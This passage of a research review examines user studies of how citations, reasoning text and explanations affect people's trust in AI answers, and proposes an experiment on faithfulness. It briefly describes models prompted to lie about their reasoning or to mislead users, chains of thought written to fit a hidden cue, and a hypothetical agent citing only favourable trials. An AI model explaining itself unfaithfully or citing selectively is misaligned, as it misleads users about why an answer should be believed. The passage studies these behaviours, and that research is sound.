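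Citations raised participants' trust in answers even when the citations were random, though random citations raised it less than relevant ones did. One citation raised trust about as much as five.

ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and software then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations had played no part in producing the answers. The citations were unfaithful by design, although many may have been correct. Readers may assume that citations show how an answer was produced. In the interviews by Kim and colleagues, one participant with high technical knowledge said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation". Nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers.

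Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked when someone moved the mouse over it, which revealed the web address. People did this for 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and they trusted those answers less than answers they did not check. The researchers see this as support for a theory of trust as "anti-monitoring", in which trusting someone means not feeling the need to watch them.

This correlation has at least two possible explanations. Doubtful people may check more, as the theory predicts, or people may become doubtful when they find that a citation is irrelevant. Answers whose random citations people had checked scored 7.55 on average, about the same as answers with no citations (7.73). Checking may therefore have cancelled the benefit of a random citation, but people checked only 193 answers, and this comparison leaves out those with relevant citations.

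A much larger experiment suggests that people are even less sensitive to quality. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults AI-generated search results on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them. Invalid links, including broken and invented ones, had the same effect as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people with less education.

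The two studies differ on whether bad citations work as well as good ones, which may be due to the kind of bad citation. A random web address from someone else's question can look out of place immediately, but an invented one can look suitable until the reader tries to open it.

Studies differ on how checking relates to trust. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI search clicked more often but spent less time evaluating the results. In experiments by Warren and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues, people who trusted the AI less used the evidence more. People may click a link to check an answer or to read more about the subject, so a high click rate isn't necessarily a sign of vigilance.

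Neither citation study measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. More trust isn't harmful in itself, and it may be deserved when the answer is accurate. But a random or broken link gives no reason to believe an answer, so any trust it adds is unearned.

### More detailed evidence, less trust, the same edits

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, an interface for asking a language model about scientific papers, to make checking more thorough. It splits each answer into separate claims and matches them with claims and evidence from the papers. It then marks unsupported claims and lists relevant points the answer left out.

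The researchers compared it with an interface that already had good citations, where clicking on part of an answer brought up the exact source passage. The 26 participants, all in research roles at NASA, used each interface to revise a 300-word draft about Mars exploration that a model had written. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of word-level edits}}{\text{length of the longer version in words}}$$

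The count excludes minor words such as "the". An untouched draft scores 1, and a draft with 100 of its 400 words replaced scores 0.75.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edits and text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly with PaperTrail, but people kept about as much of the model's text as they did with ordinary citations. People who trusted the model more also tended to edit less when they had ordinary citations (a correlation of 0.57), but there was almost no correlation with PaperTrail (0.06).

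Participants' comments suggest that lack of time was one reason. More than half mentioned it, and the researchers had asked them to aim for about 20 minutes per task. Participants also found the system slow and the screen crowded. One said that the time limit made them depend more on the AI and check less. Correcting a draft takes longer than doubting it because it requires reading technical papers and rewriting the text.

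The extra evidence may still have affected behaviour, since a study with 26 people and widely varying scores could easily have missed a moderate change. Edit counts also don't distinguish people who accepted the draft blindly from people who checked it and found it sound. A person who trusted PaperTrail to flag problems might sensibly leave the unflagged sentences alone. The researchers didn't assess whether the final texts were any better, which would have been the more useful test.

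Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement. PaperTrail's method of extracting claims recovered between 62% and 88% of the claims in two reference sets. When a claim had no match, the model might have made an error or PaperTrail might have missed the evidence for it, and users couldn't easily tell which.

### Telling people that a source is missing

In these studies, readers had to discover any problem with the sources themselves, whereas in *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) the system disclosed it. Twenty-one crowd workers saw pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other, and chose the answer they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with added notes and chose again.

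The notes were always true. Notes on the better answer listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a passage, or confirmed that the answer covered several aspects of the topic. Notes on the worse answer stated its weakness, for example "The response has no traceable origin".

Workers trusted the better answer more than the worse one in 84 of 300 comparisons without notes and in 165 of 300 with them. In 69 cases they switched from preferring the worse answer to preferring the better one. Links for each statement produced 27 of these switches, lists of passages 23, and notes on coverage 19. Each type of note appeared with different questions, so the ranking of the three isn't reliable.

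The improvement is large, but the notes came close to telling workers which answer to choose. More surprisingly, they didn't prefer the better answer in the other 45% of comparisons. Their comments show that many valued clear writing, practical advice and specific examples more than sourcing. Some dismissed citations altogether for matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. The numbers also depend heavily on a few people, because six of the 21 workers provided 60% of the comparisons.

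### When a source is more than a badge

A citation can be useful even to someone who never opens it, if the system cites sources more often when it is right. The citation is then some evidence that the answer is right. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Li and Aral, links provided no such evidence, because the researchers added them whether or not the answer was right.

Łajewska and Balog's notes were informative because they knew which answers had no source. Products can't yet detect this reliably. The models that Abbas and colleagues tested wouldn't do much better, since they cited sources about as often for claims from memory as for claims from retrieved passages.

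How much people benefit from opening a source depends on how easily they can find the decisive fact. When Theta was wrong and offered links, participants opened a link in a quarter of cases and ended with the right answer in 37% of those. They therefore both opened a link and ended with the right answer for only about 9% of the wrong answers that came with links. Making links more prominent would lead more people to open them, and Kim and colleagues suggest placing them above the explanation. Helping more of those people reach the right answer requires showing them the relevant passage, so that they don't have to search a whole page for it.

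Showing a short passage next to the claim seems most promising for questions that a document can settle, such as a date or the length of a refund period. It helps less with a synthesis of four technical papers, where PaperTrail's users could see the evidence but lacked the time to use it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which studies ways of indicating whether a chatbot's answer is factual, describes the best approach to presenting sources as still unclear.

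Easy access to sources can also make a misleading selection of them more persuasive. Warren and colleagues warn that a system could choose evidence selectively or quote it out of context to promote a false account. In the earlier example, a search agent cites three favourable trials of a cold remedy and omits five unfavourable ones. A user who reads the three cited trials will probably trust the answer more than a user who reads none. Of these interfaces, only PaperTrail lists what an answer left out, and only from papers already in its collection.

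## What user studies can and cannot show

The experiments described so far measured whether people believed, accepted or checked an answer. These measurements cannot show that an explanation is faithful, because participants see the explanation but not the process that produced the answer.

Two models could give the same answer with the same chain of thought, word for word, even if one worked the answer out through the written steps and the other copied it from a hint in the prompt and wrote steps to fit. Only the first model's chain is faithful, but participants in a user study would see identical screens, so any difference in their trust would be due to chance. How much participants trust a model therefore cannot show whether its chain of thought is faithful.

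Faithful explanations might still look different from unfaithful ones on average, perhaps because invented reasons contain more contradictions, and people might respond to the difference. But researchers could find this out only by testing separately whether the model's explanations are faithful and comparing the results with people's judgements.

Levy and colleagues made such a comparison by deleting one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning about school arithmetic and checking whether the model then wrote a later sentence differently. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence gave the length of each sprint. Deleting an earlier sentence that contained the same distance made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the question. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the later sentence. Participants scored near chance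 when picking the influential sentence, which is good evidence that people misjudge which sentences affect which, but someone who picked the wrong sentence here may still have understood the arithmetic.

### Showing people false explanations

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being a reporter who uses an AI assistant to choose headlines. GPT-3.5 suggested headlines with several kinds of justification, including one for which the researchers had prompted it to lie about its reasoning. The kind of justification made no significant difference to people's trust when they rated one response at a time, but they trusted the deliberately false justifications less when they ranked responses side by side.

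The rankings seem to show that people can detect unfaithfulness when they can compare justifications. But the researchers acknowledge that they only assumed the ordinary justifications were faithful. GPT-3.5 may have been unable to report its real reasons in either case. A model told to give a false reason may also give a less sensible one, which people could rank lower without knowing anything about the model's reasoning.

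In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) could be sure that their explanations were unfaithful, because the AI they supposedly explained didn't exist. Their 80 participants guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. They then saw predictions from the supposed AI, half of them right, and could change their guesses. Half of the participants also saw a "bogus explanation" for each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

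Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. Yet those who saw explanations reported more trust, with a median score of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. A researcher testing faithfulness might conclude from the behaviour that people had seen through the explanations, or from the ratings that they had been fooled. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which the supposed AI had no information about.

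Neither difference was statistically significant. Both groups switched in an average of 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also guessed better before seeing any predictions (70% right versus 63%), so they had less reason to switch. The study therefore doesn't establish that bogus explanations reduce agreement.

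In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), eight people rated explanations of a hate-speech classifier's decisions. Their ratings of faithfulness had almost no correlation (less than 0.03) with the thesis's measure of true faithfulness. But that measure compared the explanations with words that human annotators had marked as important, so it didn't measure the classifier's process either. The trust ratings are more informative, because they show that trust was still 96% to 98% as high when the classification was wrong as when it was right.

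### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide whether to accept a particular answer only to the extent that it helps them verify that answer. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for this purpose.

Their main example is a maze. An AI system reports that a path to the exit exists and highlights it. Finding a path can take a long time, but following the highlighted one is quick, whatever method the system used to find it. If a person can recognise every right answer and solves the remaining problems alone, then

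$$\text{team accuracy} = a + (1-a)h$$

where $a$ is the system's accuracy and $h$ is the person's own accuracy on those remaining problems. A system that is right only 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 50% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. Fok and Weld call a result complementary performance when the person and system together do better than either would alone.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. People and AI achieved complementary performance in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. In the other 24, people and AI fell short of it in 21 and achieved it even without explanations in three. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the studies' results had been published. They classed written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts as unverifiable in one study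 and verifiable in another, where the rationales were interactive. It would be a better test if independent judges who didn't know the results classified the explanations.

If the argument is right, reasoning text should help when readers can check its steps, as in a calculation or a proof, and much less when the steps are further claims they can't check. Sources should help most when a short passage settles the question. Fok and Weld give the example of a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that states where Einstein was born. Highlighted phrases in a film review are less useful, because a few favourable phrases don't show whether the whole review is favourable.

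Another of their examples shows why even a good source may not be enough. Suppose a reader wants to know which of a maze's three exits is nearest. A highlighted path to one exit proves only that someone can reach it, so the reader would need to see the shortest path to each of the three. Similarly, if a search agent cites only favourable trials of a cold remedy, a reader can't tell from them what the unfavourable trials found.

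One objection is that people may not check an answer even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports maze-task experiments that varied the effort and benefits of checking, and concludes that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. Fok and Weld partly accommodate this objection by treating verification as a matter of degree, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easy enough.

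Explanations can also reveal an error without letting anyone verify the right answer. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis but still doesn't know whether the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld accept such cases but consider them rare, since systems often make mistakes for believable reasons. Their standard is also demanding, because an explanation that helps people catch some errors is useful even if they would do better by always accepting the system's answer.

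The argument also applies only to single decisions. Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may help people learn what a system is good at, and that developers and auditors need explanations for other purposes.

### From the experiment to everyday use

The experiments by Palod, Kim, Spillner and their colleagues all used an AI system that was right half the time. Their acceptance rates would apply to a more accurate system only if people didn't adjust to its accuracy.

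In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed four reasoning questions with a model that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. They learned the correct answer after each conversation. In a fifth conversation, the model argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded 95% of students when it had always been right before, 80% when it had been right half the time and 61% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, people didn't adjust in this way. The consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%.

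So the assumption of fixed acceptance rates is reasonable for users who never learn which answers were wrong, but not for those who do. The exact rates may not apply to ordinary chatbots, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible.

The students learned from feedback how often the model was wrong, but not why. The researchers had instructed the consistently wrong model to mislead, yet the students who used it rated accidental error and deliberate instruction to mislead as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale).

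The small number of questions is another limitation. Each participant in the experiment by Palod and colleagues judged eight problems, four of which were the same for everyone. Using the same problems makes the groups easier to compare, but one unusual problem can affect every result. Many of the models used are also old.

Participants also had little at stake. They could earn at most $5 in Palod and colleagues' experiment, and Spillner and colleagues offered a place on a leaderboard. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their headline task didn't create the uncertainty that Lee and See's definition of trust requires. A patient choosing a treatment has much more reason to check an answer. But experiments can also make people unusually suspicious. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, which may have made them harder to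 persuade than ordinary users.

Most experiments last a single session. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that such studies can't show whether an effect persists. It describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised it was imperfect. It also warns that measures of trust and reliance may not show whether people's own judgement gets worse over months of use.

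Participants' ratings are a poor substitute for observing their behaviour. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants who said they checked a model's output completely had accepted its summaries uncritically. Stated trust also did not match behaviour in the experiment by Martin-Boyle and colleagues.

### How many judgements a study needs

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 54% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer and 47% when they saw a two-sided explanation. Suppose these are the true rates, and researchers want an 80% chance (80% power) of finding a difference that is significant at the usual 5% level. The number of wrong-answer judgements they need in each condition is

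$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4975}{0.07^2} \approx 800$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Palod and colleagues had about 100 such judgements per condition, which gives only about a 17% chance of detecting the difference. The observed gap would have to be about 14 percentage points to reach significance, twice the true size, so any significant result would exaggerate the effect.

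Even 800 judgements are too few if each person gives several, because trusting people tend to accept more answers than sceptical people do. If each person gives $m$ judgements and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number of judgements is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With four judgements per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so each condition needs about 1,280 judgements from 320 people.

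Collecting more ratings from the same few people therefore helps much less than recruiting more people. Aziz's thesis has 9,600 ratings, or 800 for each kind of explanation on each scale, all from eight people. With the same correlation of 0.2, those 800 ratings would give about as much information as 38 independent ones for estimating how people in general would respond. The study can compare explanations more precisely, since each person rated all of them.

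Showing that an explanation helps users tell right answers from wrong ones takes even more data, because researchers have to compare how much it changes acceptance of right answers with how much it changes acceptance of wrong ones. If acceptance rates are near 50%, detecting a 7-point difference between those effects takes about 1,600 judgements of right answers and 1,600 of wrong ones in each condition, before allowing for repeated judgements.

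A small study that finds no significant effect doesn't show that there is none. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. Given the study's confidence interval, the true rate with explanations could be anywhere from roughly 32% to 44%, so explanations might have made people noticeably worse at rejecting wrong advice, or slightly better.

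*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found a justification for the sample size in only 26 of 220 papers on user studies. Those 26 papers tended to have larger samples.

### What real conversations add

Chat logs avoid several of these problems because they record people using chatbots for their own purposes. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations. A language model classified the messages, and 368,644 of them were responses to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users visibly checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these cases.

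These reactions were concentrated in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when users wanted technical help (14.0%) than writing help (5.2%). An experiment with only one kind of task would miss this variation.

The answers referred to research, experts, reports or other authorities in 31.9% of cases but included a written web address in only 1.33%. Users may have seen more sources than this, because the exported logs don't always preserve links. In the logs from the search engine Perplexity, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no surviving source.

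The results for reasoning text depend on where the conversations came from. In ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, visible reasoning was associated more with users challenging an answer than with asking for support. In WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their conversations collected, it was associated more with asking for support. The two collections differ in their users, models and export formats, so neither result shows that the reasoning caused the reaction. A log that contains reasoning text also doesn't show that the user read it.

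People did more checking and challenging after answers with links, but the links may not have made them sceptical. Chatbots may give more links on disputed subjects, where people would argue anyway. Kim and colleagues could rule out this explanation because they assigned links at random.

The logs also don't record whether each answer was right, so researchers can't use them to calculate overreliance or discrimination. They don't record clicks on sources either. The analysis excludes answers the user never replied to, so the results would not include someone who found an error on another website and closed the chat.

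The classification is uncertain too. One person reviewed 200 messages the model had labelled as checking and agreed with 89% of the labels, then reviewed 200 labelled as challenging and agreed with 92%. Nobody measured how many such messages the model missed.

### An experiment that separates the questions

Studies often change several things at once. *When AI Persuades* (2026), for instance, compares right answers that have valid explanations with wrong answers justified in the same format. Any difference in trust could come from the answer or from the explanation. An experiment should therefore independently vary whether the explanation is faithful, whether the answer is right and whether people can check the evidence.

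Researchers could build it from tests that already exist:

1. Give a model many questions with and without a cue, such as a user's suggested answer. Sometimes the cue should be right and sometimes wrong.
2. Remove the cue and edit the stated reasons to find out which of them changes the answer. Classify an explanation as faithful if the answer depends on the reasons it gives, and as unfaithful if the answer ignores those reasons and follows a cue that the explanation leaves out.
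3. Have a separate group rate how convincing the explanations are, then choose faithful and unfaithful ones with similar ratings and lengths.
4. Show these to new participants, with right and wrong answers in equal numbers. Give half of the participants the passage or calculation that settles each question.
5. Record which answers people accept, then ask them to predict the model's answers to new questions, including some with a different cue.

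The explanations in the third step need to be matched because participants might otherwise prefer the faithful ones just for being better written. The classification in the second step would still be imperfect, since existing tests of faithfulness sometimes disagree. Researchers should use more than one test and leave out the unclear cases.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| People accept more right and more wrong answers with either kind of explanation than with none | Plausible text persuades people, whether or not it is faithful |
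| Discrimination improves only when people can check the evidence, and equally for both kinds of explanation | Fok and Weld are right about single decisions |
| Discrimination is better with faithful explanations even when people can't check the evidence | Faithful text contains signs of error that readers can use |
| Faithful explanations improve only the predictions about new questions | Faithfulness helps people learn how the system behaves |

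To establish the first result, researchers need another group that sees only the answers. If faithful and unfaithful explanations gave similar results, researchers would also need a sample large enough to rule out a difference that matters in practice.

Testing whether evidence changes the effect of faithfulness on discrimination means comparing eight combinations of conditions, so the sample would have to be large in any case. With acceptance rates near 50%, detecting a 7-point effect would take about 3,200 judgements for each combination, or 25,600 in total, before allowing for repeated judgements. Detecting only effects of 15 points or more would take about 5,600 in total.
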